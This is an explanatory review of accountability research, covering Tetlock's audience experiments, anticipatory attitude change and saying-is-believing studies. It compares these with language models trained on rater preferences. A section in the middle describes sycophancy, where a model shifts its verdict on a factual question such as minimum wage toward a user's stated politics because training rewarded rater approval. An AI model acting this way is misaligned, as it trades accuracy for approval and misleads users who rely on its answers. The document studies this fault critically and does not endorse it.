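# Accountability to a known audience: how people and language models shift stated views toward their evaluators

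## Accountability, audiences and training on human approval

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's views or choices to someone else. Research on it goes back to studies of negotiators in the early 1970s. One of its best-known findings is that people who know the views of the person they must answer to tend to shift their own stated views toward that person's. Language models can behave in a way that seems similar, and may answer a political question differently when told that the user is conservative or liberal. Developers train these models partly on raters' judgments of their answers, so the models, like people, have been evaluated by others. Whether the similarity extends beyond behavior depends on how accountability affects people and how the models are trained.

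### What counts as accountability

The expectation of having to explain oneself can be explicit or implicit, and it can exist even if nobody ever asks for the explanation. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* (Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues, 2022) shows how psychologists usually create this expectation. Seventy-three Jewish-Israeli students read short, mostly ambiguous descriptions of possible terror attacks and decided whether to shoot the suspect. The experimenter told one group that a researcher would later interview them about the rationale for their decisions, and the other that their answers would stay anonymous. Students who expected the interview chose to shoot less often, mainly if they had earlier predicted that they would feel little shame over civilian deaths.

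The definition of accountability requires more than being watched. According to Hall, Frink and Buckley's (2015) review of the field, *An accountability account*, the person must also believe that someone may require an explanation, expect rewards or penalties to depend on the evaluation, and have some audience in mind. They treat accountability as a state of mind, so a formal duty to report matters only as far as the person perceives it.

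Accountability involves more than expecting to communicate a view. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, contrast their work with experiments in which participants expected to pass their views on to a third party with no independent knowledge of the subject. An accountable person faces a listener who may know as much or more, and who can object. People tend to explain others' behaviour by character and neglect circumstances. Expecting to pass on a view can make this error worse, while expecting to justify one can reduce it. Accountability experiments often involve a tape recorder, which could make participants self-conscious. The recorder cannot explain the differences among the accountable groups in the 1989 experiment, because all of them expected it.

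The effect of having one's name attached to an answer is harder to separate from that of accountability. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked 150 students to write an essay on exploring Saturn and grade it themselves on an 11-point scale. Students who expected to defend their grades by name gave themselves 7.21 on average. Those who expected to defend them in writing but anonymously gave themselves 7.94, which did not differ reliably from the 8.27 of students who had to defend nothing. In this task, then, being identifiable lowered the grades. The separation was imperfect, since only 28 of 49 anonymous students believed they would have to justify their grades, against 40 of 45 identifiable ones, although the difference in grades remained after a statistical correction for that belief. Grading one's own essay for a reader of unknown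 opinions also differs considerably from stating a political view to a known partisan.

More recent work suggests that asking people for reasons may do little when their answers have no consequences. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied the tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when their wrongdoing benefits the judge. In three preregistered studies with 2,239 participants, holding people accountable for their judgments did not weaken the tendency. The researchers suspect that accountability is especially weak without outside scrutiny or consequences, two elements of the stricter definition.

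In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) ask who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these can change what people say they think, how they actually think, or both. Philip Tetlock told Julie Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability is "not a single independent variable", and that its many different effects are therefore unsurprising.

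### Three predictions

In 1985, Tetlock proposed a theory of those effects called the social contingency model of judgment and choice, which likens decision-makers to politicians. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a practitioners' guide to the literature, the theory assumes that having to account for one's conduct is a universal problem of social life, that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, and that they prefer the solution that takes the least effort. That solution depends on whether they know the audience's opinions and whether they have already taken a stand.

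When people know the opinions of the audience they must answer to and have not yet committed themselves, the theory predicts a strategic attitude shift, in which they move their stated view toward the audience's. Tetlock called the rule behind this the acceptability heuristic. People adopt the position they can most easily see will be acceptable, which spares them the work of weighing the alternatives. Similarly, negotiators find it harder to compromise when they must justify the outcome to the people they represent, who usually want a tough line.

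Two accounts of how this shift happens differ in what they imply about sincerity. The shift may be a well-practised social reflex that needs little thought. Or it may come from preparing for the conversation. A person who imagines how a liberal listener thinks will have more liberal arguments in mind when forming an opinion, and may end up partly persuaded. Tetlock and colleagues saw that timing could distinguish these accounts. A reflex should appear whether or not people have had time to write down their thoughts first, but a shift that depends on imagining the listener should be much larger when they have.

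When people don't know their audience's opinions, they can't shift toward them. The theory predicts that they will instead engage in preemptive self-criticism, thinking through possible objections in advance. In earlier experiments consistent with this prediction, people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident in predicting how others would behave. However, people can also avoid sharp disagreement with less effort by choosing the middle of the scale. A moderate answer is therefore poor evidence of careful thought, and researchers have to examine the reasoning as well as the position.

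The third prediction is that people who have already taken a stand will mostly engage in defensive bolstering, producing reasons for their position and neglecting reasons against it. They do this because changing their position would make them look as if they lacked conviction. In one study of business decisions, managers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. The timing of accountability also affects how people process evidence. Psych Safety describes a murder-trial study by Tetlock in which accountability made people process the evidence more carefully only if they learned they would be held accountable before they saw the evidence.

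Real situations mix these conditions. People may guess at an unknown audience's opinions and shift toward that guess while still thinking hard about objections, or take a known audience's view seriously enough to change their own minds. The three predictions are therefore best read as tendencies. The 1989 experiment broadly supported them but also had an unexpected result about timing.

### Scoring how a person reasons

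To test the second and third predictions, researchers needed a measure of thinking that does not depend on which side a person takes. They used integrative complexity, which scores a text from 1 to 7. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, divide it into two parts. Differentiation is recognising different dimensions of a question or different perspectives on it. Integration is connecting them, for example by weighing a trade-off or finding a principle that covers both sides. A text must differentiate perspectives before it can integrate them, so the lower part of the scale depends on differentiation and the upper part on integration.

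Answers about capital punishment from the 1989 experiment illustrate the different scores. A participant who scored 1 called the death penalty barbaric, said that a civilised society does not kill its citizens to avenge any crime, however evil, and could not see why others found this hard to understand. A participant who scored 3 was torn because some crimes seem to demand the ultimate penalty, yet courts make mistakes and may execute an innocent person. This answer included both considerations but did not relate them to each other. A participant who scored 5 explained the disagreement by saying that victims want revenge and criminals want leniency. This participant thought leniency was sometimes justified but on balance supported execution, though only for especially vicious crimes and only where guilt is beyond doubt.

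Even numbers mark transitions between these levels. A score of 7 requires awareness of complex trade-offs between values or of complex relations between ways of seeing the issue, and no answer in the experiment reached it. Low scores are normal. Most scores on the short written tests that psychologists first used fell between 1 and 2, so a difference of half a point between groups can be substantial.

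A text's score does not depend on which side it takes or whether its reasoning is correct. The answer that scored 1 opposed the death penalty and the one that scored 5 supported it, but a blunt demand for execution would also score 1. Suedfeld and colleagues require new scorers to reach 85 per cent agreement with an expert, or a correlation of .85, usually after a workshop of up to two weeks. In the 1989 experiment, two scorers reached a correlation of .87, and one of them knew neither the hypotheses nor which condition each text came from.

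Researchers can score the complexity of almost any connected prose, including speeches and newspaper articles, so in principle they can score a language model's answers too. But scores rise somewhat with longer texts, longer sentences and more time to plan, and written answers tend to score higher than spoken ones. Psychologists also disagree about whether people change their complexity deliberately or without noticing. A chat assistant's fluent, balanced essay could score high even if the assistant did nothing like a worried person's search for objections.

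### How raters' preferences shape a language model

Nobody tells a language model in ordinary use that it will have to defend its answer in ten minutes. Evaluation enters earlier, during training.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text contains political arguments from many sides and many clues about what sort of person holds which opinion, so a pretrained model can continue a conservative's speech as easily as a liberal's. To turn the model into an assistant, developers usually train it next on sample conversations in which the assistant replies the way they want.

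Preference training then adjusts the model to produce answers that raters prefer. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. The rater may be a person following guidelines or another model using written principles. Repeating this over many prompts produces a large set of comparisons.

Raters cannot judge every answer that training requires, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, the reward r. In the usual form, the difference between two rewards fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

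P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 per cent. A response with a one-point lead has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one with a two-point lead has about an 88 per cent chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

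In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model diverges from its earlier version, because a model trained on reward alone can start producing odd text that happens to score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the raters are human. Some variants train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers also train current models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Questions about gun control or immigration don't have such answers, so raters' preferences have more influence on how models learn to respond to them.

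The reward model learns which answer a rater would choose. Accuracy counts only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. If they also favour answers that agree with the user, training can strengthen agreement too.

The resulting fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a user's views or wishes even when this makes its answers less accurate or consistent. Before chat assistants existed, Tetlock and Mellers warned of "sycophantic attitude shifting" among intelligence analysts whose agencies reward them for pleasing policymakers. Adjusting to the user is appropriate in some cases, such as when a conservative asks for arguments that would persuade other conservatives. It is sycophantic if two users ask whether a minimum wage reduces employment and the model gives them opposite verdicts only because one has mentioned voting Republican. At least one of those answers depends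 on who asked and not on the evidence.

This looks much like the strategic attitude shift, but it arises differently. A person in the laboratory expects a particular conversation and adjusts to it. A language model's weights were shaped by past comparisons, and in ordinary use its replies bring no immediate reward or penalty. The user is also usually not the rater whose choices shaped the model. Even so, each of Tetlock's situations has a rough counterpart in a chat. A user can state their politics, give no hint of them, or challenge an answer the model has already given. People tend to shift toward an audience's views when they know them, think harder when they don't, and defend a position they have already stated. Does a model told a user's politics behave like a person told an audience's politics?

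## Opinions that shift before an expected discussion

People sometimes change the opinion they state when they learn that they will have to discuss it or hear a persuasive message about it, before either happens. Psychologists call this anticipatory attitude change. Most of the experiments date from the 1960s and 1970s. They were less demanding than Tetlock's accountability experiments, since many participants expected only to hear a speech and fill in a questionnaire. In several of them, the experimenters called the event off and measured opinions afterwards, which gives a way to check whether people meant what they had said.

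### The Cialdini experiments

In *Attitudinal Politics* (1973), Cialdini, Levy, Herman and Evenbeck told participants in writing that a peer disagreed with them about an issue. Some participants expected to discuss it with the peer, while others expected only to record their views in private. Those who expected an immediate discussion of an issue that mattered little to them moved toward the middle of the scale, and so toward the peer, before either side had offered an argument. When the researchers said the discussion would not happen, opinions returned to roughly where they had started.

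Cialdini and colleagues followed this up with two experiments in *Elastic Shifts of Opinion* (1976). The first grouped participants by how important an issue was to them personally. For female high-school students, one such issue was whether to wait a year after school before marrying. The second varied whether a university policy, such as comprehensive exams for final-year students, would take effect immediately or only years later. Participants tended to move toward the position of the peer they expected to talk to when the issue mattered little to them, and away from it when the issue mattered a lot. On important issues they also thought of arguments for their own side. The shifts were "elastic" because opinions sprang back once the discussion was called off.

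The numbers behind these results are weaker than the descriptions suggest. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the experiments on anticipatory change in a meta-analysis and recalculated each result on a common scale:

d = (mean opinion of the warned group − mean opinion of the unwarned group) / standard deviation

A positive d means that people who knew what was coming stood closer to the opposing view than people who did not. In the 1973 experiment, d was 0.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest move away from the peer to a large move toward them. In the first 1976 experiment, d averaged −0.02, but it was 0.29 on unimportant issues and −0.31 on important ones. In the second, the corresponding figures were 0.35 and −0.23. All the confidence intervals include zero because the groups contained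 only 15 to 39 people. Wood and Quinn also made a cautious adjustment for how the original researchers had calculated change, without which the 1973 figure would be about 0.27. The main support for the Cialdini results is that the same pattern appeared in both 1976 experiments.

### Why an opinion might move early

Cialdini and his colleagues explained the shifts as moderation. People about to argue with a stranger want to seem reasonable, and a position near the middle looks open-minded and is easy to defend whatever the stranger thinks.

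McGuire and Millman had proposed a different explanation in 1965. Someone who expects a strong argument may worry about looking gullible if it persuades them, so they shift toward its position beforehand to leave less of their opinion for it to change. The worry is mainly about self-respect, so it doesn't require anyone to be watching. McGuire and Millman expected this early shift more on matters of taste than on matters of fact, because people who change their minds about a fact can attribute the change to being open to evidence.

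People might also really change their minds, because they begin to think through the other side's case or treat someone's disagreement as a reason to doubt their own view. These explanations correspond roughly to three motives that Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, found in earlier theories: having good relations with other people, holding a coherent and favourable view of oneself, and understanding the issue accurately.

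The explanations are hard to separate because researchers nearly always warned people of a message from the other side of the scale, so a person who moved toward the middle also moved toward the speaker. In *Self-Esteem and Consistency as Determinants of Anticipatory Opinion Change*, Cooper and Jones (1970) made some progress on the narrower question of whether people shift to protect their self-esteem or to keep their beliefs consistent. They repeated and extended a study that had supported consistency over self-esteem, and concluded that its result was an artefact of the method. Their second experiment favoured the self-esteem explanation.

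The explanations for the shift make different predictions. People can moderate their opinion without knowing the other person's position, but they can shift toward that position beforehand only if they know it or can guess it. Moderation should be strongest when others will hear the answer. If the shift comes from thinking about the issue, distraction should weaken it, and it should persist if the discussion is cancelled.

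### Testing the explanations against 20 studies

Wood and Quinn found 20 suitable studies that measured opinions after the warning and before the message. Opinions shifted toward the message by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.46. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average warned person was closer to the message than about 64 per cent of unwarned people. Opinions therefore shift before the message arrives, but the size of the shift varied between studies by more than chance would explain, and those differences bear on why it happens.

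Wood and Quinn argue against moderation partly because people who knew only the topic barely shifted, by an average of 0.11 across three studies. This is weak evidence, since the three studies had only 77 warned participants in total and the interval, from −0.25 to 0.46, includes the overall average. Wood and Quinn also excluded a topic-only condition from a 1975 experiment by Hass, in which opinions shifted by 1.32, because participants knew that they would hear a highly persuasive message and could guess that it would oppose them. An earlier synthesis by Johnson and Eagly (1989) did find moderation in five studies where people expected to state their views to others whose opinions they didn't know.

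The speaker's identity made a much larger difference. Opinions shifted by 0.71 toward an expert and by −0.04 toward a peer. They also shifted more when participants heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88) than when only the experimenter vouched for it (0.34). Early agreement predicts this pattern, because a person has more reason to fear giving way to a strong argument. The pattern would also be expected if people sensibly treat an expert's opinion as evidence. McGuire and Millman's prediction about matters of taste did badly, as opinions shifted by 0.78 on factual issues and 0.30 on subjective ones. However, the studies of factual issues also tended to use experts and messages described as persuasive, and there were too few studies to separate these influences.

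The figure for peers is especially hard to interpret. It comes from three studies: the 1973 Cialdini experiment, the first 1976 experiment and a 1977 experiment by Petty. Petty's topic had immediate consequences for participants, and many participants in the 1976 experiment considered the issue important. Their resistance pulls the average down, so −0.04 doesn't show that people ignore a peer's opinion. Sears (1967), in *Social Anxiety, Opinion Structure, and Opinion Change*, found that a peer can matter a good deal. Telling participants that they would meet a highly critical peer to discuss an issue on which they felt poorly informed made them change their opinions more after a persuasive message.

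The comparison between public and private answers has the same problem. Wood and Quinn found an average shift of 0.40 in 16 studies where participants expected to answer privately and −0.14 in the two where they expected to discuss or defend their views. If people shift to impress others, they should shift more when others will hear them, not less. The two public studies appear to be the 1976 Cialdini experiment and Petty's, since their results average almost exactly −0.14. If so, the comparison is largely between important issues and unimportant ones.

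A better test compares people within the same experiment. Cialdini and colleagues (1973) and Deaux (1968) both varied whether participants expected a face-to-face discussion or a private questionnaire, using topics of little personal importance. Participants who expected the discussion shifted by 0.87, and those who expected to answer privately shifted by 0.29. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .08), but Wood and Quinn accept that concern for appearances probably produced change here. *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* (Druckman and Rozelle, 1975) similarly found that participants were more willing to compromise their own position when they expected an audience to evaluate them in a debate than when the debate would be private. However, these participants were choosing what to argue, which they could do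 without pretending to believe it.

The results for thinking are clearer, and they count against the idea that people shift by persuading themselves. In two studies that distracted participants after the warning, opinions still shifted by 0.60. In four studies that asked participants to write down their thoughts first, the average shift disappeared (−0.02). Thinking also seems to explain why people resist on issues that affect them. Across the three experiments that varied involvement, warned participants moved away from the coming message on involving topics (−0.31) and hardly moved on uninvolving ones (0.07). The second figure comes largely from one big experiment by Wu in 1984, which found almost no shift, while the two Cialdini experiments found moderate ones. An "involving" topic here is mostly one that will soon have consequences for the participant. A student may feel strongly about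 capital punishment without being involved in this sense, so these results are weak evidence about how firmly people hold their political convictions.

Early agreement was also short-lived. In McGuire and Millman's experiment, warned participants' opinions were 0.24 closer to the message than unwarned participants' before they read it, but no closer afterwards. Across 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, warned people agreed with it 0.38 less than unwarned people. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning threatens people in different ways. When the topic doesn't matter much to them, people protect their self-image by agreeing early, without much thought. They defend their existing opinion if the topic matters to them or once the message arrives.

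This is a reasonable reading of the studies as a whole, but most of them tested people who expected to hear a speech and answer a private questionnaire. The overall figure of 0.37 is therefore a poor estimate of how far people shift toward someone they must answer to. The closest evidence comes from the participants in the 1968 and 1973 experiments who expected a face-to-face discussion. They shifted much more, and a good explanation is that they wanted to look reasonable to the other person.

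### What happens when the discussion is off

In *Anticipatory Belief Change* (1976), Hass and Mann asked whether these shifts are persuasion or impression management. Participants learned that an expert would give a highly persuasive talk against their view on a factual question. Those who expected to hear the talk shifted considerably, by 1.01 in one experiment and 1.16 in the other. Others, who were told about the talk but did not expect to hear it, did not change their opinions significantly. If knowing that an expert disagreed had been enough to persuade participants, both groups should have shifted. Cooper and Jones had found the same thing, so the shift seems to depend on expecting to face the argument.

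Hass and Mann then told some of the participants who had expected to hear the talk that it had been cancelled. Six experiments in the meta-analysis allow a comparison of the shift before and after such a cancellation. They include those already described and a 1984 experiment by McFarland and colleagues, which used an expert and a factual issue.

| Experiment | Shift while people expected the event | Shift after cancellation |
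|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, 1973 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Cialdini and colleagues, 1976, first experiment | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Petty, 1977 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| McFarland and colleagues, 1984 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Hass and Mann, 1976, first experiment | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Hass and Mann, 1976, second experiment | 1.16 | 0.57 |

The shift toward the other side fell in all six. Wood and Quinn added McGuire and Millman's experiment and put the average shift remaining after cancellation at 0.08, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.25, so on average people returned close to their old opinions. But the experiments that gave elastic shifts their name give this conclusion little support, because on the recalculated figures their participants had hardly shifted in the first place. Hass and Mann's participants had shifted a long way and seem to have come only about halfway back, though this is uncertain because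 the intervals for both remaining shifts just include zero.

Returning to an old opinion after hearing that a meeting is off counts against lasting persuasion, because a person convinced by the other side's arguments would have no reason to change back. It doesn't show that the person was insincere, because someone who believed the new opinion when they stated it could also change back. A person who agrees early to protect their self-respect may believe what they say for as long as they feel threatened. Wood and Quinn suspect that this kind of agreement happens outside awareness, since it would hardly protect anyone's self-respect if they noticed themselves doing it. A person might also have the other side's arguments in mind while preparing for a discussion and stop thinking about them afterwards.

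Participants give the second answer to an experimenter, who is also an audience, so it isn't direct evidence of what they think either. In Hass and Mann's study, people who had just stated a new opinion may have stuck to some of it to avoid looking fickle. Whether a shift lasts therefore doesn't show whether it was sincere. None of the studies that Wood and Quinn reviewed measured how aware people were of their own shifts, and few measured their motives directly.

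### When saying becomes believing

Anticipatory attitude change concerns what people say before a conversation. Higgins and Rholes (1978) examined how tailoring a message to a listener affects the speaker afterwards. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the procedure. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be interpreted kindly or unkindly, for example as adventurous or reckless. They then described him to a listener who would try to identify him from the description. Participants had heard that this listener either liked or disliked the man, and they described him more favourably to a listener who liked him. When they later tried to recall the essay, their memories leaned the same way as their descriptions, even among participants who were first asked two weeks later.

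Participants who knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a description did not show the bias if they never wrote one. The effect, which became known as "saying is believing", therefore required writing the message. Higgins and Rholes thought that putting a slanted description into words made the matching details easier to remember.

Echterhoff and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation. They asked 65 students in Cologne to describe a man called Michael to a listener called Armin, who supposedly had to pick Michael out from 30 other people. As usual, the students described Michael more favorably when Armin liked him than when Armin disliked him. Independent raters scored the descriptions on a scale from −5 to 5, and the averages were 1.00 and −0.86 respectively. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told the students whether Armin had identified Michael, then asked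 them to recall the essay as exactly as they could.

When Armin had succeeded, the students' memories followed his attitude, with average ratings of 0.84 and −0.63. When he had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, a difference well within chance. All of the students had written their descriptions before they heard the result, so the writing alone could not have produced the bias. Echterhoff and colleagues propose that people use a listener's view to work out what an ambiguous person is really like, but stop relying on that view if the listener fails to recognise the person from a description that matches it.

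The result could instead mean that failure discouraged students from repeating what they had said. A second experiment avoided this problem by varying whether the reader belonged to the students' own group. Students' memories of the essay were in line with what they had written when the reader was in their own group, but not when the reader was an outsider. The difference depended on how far they trusted the reader's judgement of other people. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) describe how this replaced the original, purely cognitive explanation with one based on "shared reality", the experience of seeing something as another person does. According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), people have that experience only if they perceive that their inner states match, and agreement in outward behaviour alone is not enough.

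The motive for tailoring a message therefore seems to matter. In a 2024 conference talk, Wagner and Echterhoff reported that people who slanted their message for other reasons, such as money, did not show the memory bias. But in 2002 Todorov found that when participants were explicitly told to describe the man in a way that suited the audience, the slant no longer affected their overall impression of him but still affected what they remembered. People may therefore correct their judgement for a slant they know about and still misremember the evidence.

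Several researchers have reproduced the basic effect since 1978, including Sedikides in 1990 and Todorov in 2002. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) reports it both online and face to face. The effect has limits. In the experiment in *Relational Motives Driving Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, people adjusted their message and later misremembered only if they had rated the listener as a desirable partner. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (2021) reports no general effect of the audience's attitude when people wrote for a large group, and a bias only if the group seemed both united in its opinion and trustworthy. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017) found that German participants did show the bias with a Turkish audience when it consisted of three people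 who all agreed. Pinelli and colleagues (2022) found that when a speaker addresses more than one audience, the speaker's memory is biased only toward the audience that had identified the person from the description.

These exceptions mostly fit the idea that speakers adopt the view of an audience they trust, but researchers devised that idea partly to explain when the effect fails. Many of the studies also come from Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators. Related research gives some reason for caution. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss their failure to reproduce a major experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that supposedly leads people to align their attitudes with what they have said. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, and their result doesn't directly bear on memory for ambiguous behaviour.

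A message that begins as an adjustment to someone else can end up shaping what the speaker believes, so a speaker who later repeats the slanted account may be wholly sincere. But the students in Cologne had never met Michael and had no prior opinion of him. People who discuss abortion or taxation with a partisan usually already have an opinion, and the cancelled discussions suggest that they can often return to it.

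## Facing a liberal, a conservative or a stranger: Tetlock's 1983 experiment

Experiments on anticipatory attitude change mostly measured the opinions people stated. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Tetlock also measured how people reasoned before stating them. He varied whether people knew the politics of the person they would answer to, which let him test his predictions about strategic attitude shifts and preemptive self-criticism in one experiment.

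### The four groups

Kunka (1985) describes the procedure in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*. Tetlock told all participants that they would give their positions on three current social issues in a short questionnaire. The control group heard nothing more. The other three groups learned that another student would see their answers and that they would have to explain and justify them to this student face to face. Tetlock told one of these groups that the student held consistently liberal views on the issues, told another that the student's views were consistently conservative, and told the third nothing about the student's views.

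Before filling in the questionnaire, all participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue. Tetlock assured the accountable participants that their partner would see the questionnaire but not these notes. He scored the notes for integrative complexity and compared the number of liberal and conservative thoughts in them. He could then compare each person's private reasoning with the position they were about to defend.

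### What changed

Participants who expected to meet a liberal gave more liberal answers than the control group, and those who expected to meet a conservative gave more conservative ones. Both groups expected to have to justify their answers, but their notes were no more complex than the control group's. Participants who knew nothing about their partner's views wrote significantly more complex notes than any other group. So expecting to explain their answers made people think harder only when they didn't know what the other person thought.

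Agreeing with a stranger is difficult because an answer that would please a liberal might start an argument with a conservative. Kunka recounts a 1979 study by Meehan, Woll and Abbott in which participants filled in a questionnaire on moral attitudes. They consistently raised their scores when answering as if applying for a job with a conservative organisation, and lowered them when the imaginary employer was liberal. When the researchers simply asked them to make a good impression, 12 raised their scores, 8 lowered them and 5 didn't change them. Because the participants were role-playing on request, the study shows only that they could suit their answers to an audience, and that they had no shared idea of a good answer when no audience was specified.

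Tetlock had also expected participants who didn't know their partner's views to choose the middle of the scale, but they instead gave slightly more liberal answers than the control group. He suggested they had guessed that a fellow student would probably be liberal, while Kunka thought they might have considered themselves moderate enough already. The difference from the control group was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

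Tetlock later saw a practical use for an audience whose views are unknown. According to Psych Safety, his 1985 essay recommended further research on "multiple advocacy", Alexander George's proposal that people from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases in a structured debate. George thought it crucial that the organisation's leaders not reveal their own views.

Some participants who knew their partner's views did not shift toward them. Tetlock and colleagues report that these people reasoned in more complex ways than those who shifted. This fits the theory, since a person who intends to disagree has objections to prepare for. However, participants decided for themselves whether to shift, and those who already saw several sides of an issue may have been less willing to adopt their partner's view.

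### Public answers and private notes

Participants who knew their partner's politics shifted their questionnaire answers much more than the political balance of their notes. Tetlock took this as a sign that they were managing the impression they made. If they had come to believe the partner's view while preparing for the discussion, their notes should have shifted about as much as their answers.

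The comparison is informative but imperfect, because a questionnaire answer and a count of liberal thoughts measure different things. A person can list the same arguments as before but give some of them more weight. The notes also weren't wholly private, since participants knew the researchers would read them.

Participants could also have given answers that differed from their notes without lying. Kunka draws on a 1981 proposal by Hass that an attitude is a range of positions a person could accept, rather than a single point. Someone mildly in favour of the death penalty might be equally comfortable saying that it suits only the worst murders and that the state should keep it. They could stress the first to a liberal and the second to a conservative without misrepresenting themselves. Hass's research suggests that people notice shifts within this range less than shifts that take them outside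 it.

Kunka also pointed out that Tetlock's data do not include each participant's initial politics. The results, like those of most experiments on anticipatory attitude change, therefore cannot show whether participants conformed to their partner or moved to the middle. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's politics first and then look at those who already agree with their partner. A liberal paired with another liberal should become more liberal if they want to please their partner, but less liberal if they want to look moderate.

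At least one later study failed to reproduce Tetlock's result for complexity. For an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. In one condition, as in Tetlock's unknown-audience condition, students expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know. The other students answered anonymously. Accountability did not reliably raise complexity (p = .324), nor did it reliably lead students to weigh opposing views more relative to elaborating a single view (p = .71).

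However, more students dropped out when they expected to explain themselves (p = .007). If those most worried about being challenged left, those who stayed would have had the least reason to look for objections. Ploger's result is therefore weak evidence against the effect in people who can't easily leave. The dropouts also suggest that some people respond to an unknown audience by avoiding the conversation.

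### Fewer errors when the warning comes early

In three other experiments, Tetlock tested whether accountability also makes judgments more accurate. He used tasks in which people make well-known errors, and accountability reduced each error. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) summarise the results in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*.

The first, also from 1983, was about first impressions. People judging a legal case usually give too much weight to the evidence they see first and interpret later evidence to fit it. This effect disappeared among accountable participants, who also remembered the evidence better. The second, from 1985, was about how readers infer an author's beliefs from an essay. Readers tend to assume that an essay expresses its author's real beliefs, even when the author had little choice about which side to argue. Accountable readers made this mistake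 less because they paid more attention to the pressures on the author.

The third experiment is the most useful for judging accuracy, because the researchers knew the right answers. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Some participants expected their responses to remain anonymous. Others learned, either before or after seeing the first 16 answers, that they would have to justify their responses.

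Participants who learned beforehand that they would be held accountable formed more complex impressions of the test-takers than anonymous participants or those who learned of their accountability afterwards. They also predicted the test-takers' answers more accurately, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. Tetlock and Boettger report that the more complex thinking statistically accounted for both of these improvements.

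The benefit of accountability seems to come from how people take in the evidence. If accountable people were only more cautious about what they reported, a late warning should have worked as well as an early one, because both groups had to justify the same predictions. But someone who has already formed an impression may not have noticed, or may no longer remember, the details that would have counted against it. Timing mattered in the same way in the murder-trial study.

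Accountability does more than make people try harder. Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that making a task more important can increase overconfidence, whereas accountability reduces it. A person who cares about being right can put more effort into supporting a first guess, but having to face someone who might disagree gives them a reason to look for its weaknesses.

### When more thought makes a judgment worse

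In all these tasks, people did better by considering more of the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger asked what happens when some of the evidence is irrelevant. Earlier research had found a "dilution effect", in which people make less extreme predictions from a useful fact when it comes with irrelevant ones.

They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned only his study hours. Others also learned, for example, that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80 per cent of raters had judged each of these extra facts useless for predicting grades. Two further groups received additional relevant facts that either contradicted or supported the study hours. For instance, the Robert who studied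 31 hours might find most of his courses boring, or extremely interesting.

Half the participants expected a recorded interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions, and the other half answered confidentially. The experimenters told everyone that the average grade was about 3.0 and to predict that grade if the information seemed useless. The table gives the average distance of the participants' predictions from 3.0 and the complexity of their written impressions of Robert.

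| Facts about Robert | Distance from 3.0: unaccountable | Distance from 3.0: accountable | Complexity: unaccountable | Complexity: accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| With contradicting facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| With supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by a little under half among unaccountable participants and by more than four-fifths among accountable ones. Accountable participants who knew that Robert studied 31 hours a week, and also that he was cheerful and played tennis, predicted that he would be a nearly average student. The same happened when participants judged how likely a therapy patient called David was to be a child abuser. Irrelevant details, such as his liking for jokes and a back injury from skiing, reduced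 the average prediction's distance from the midpoint of an 11-point scale from 2.35 points to 1.45 among unaccountable participants, and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

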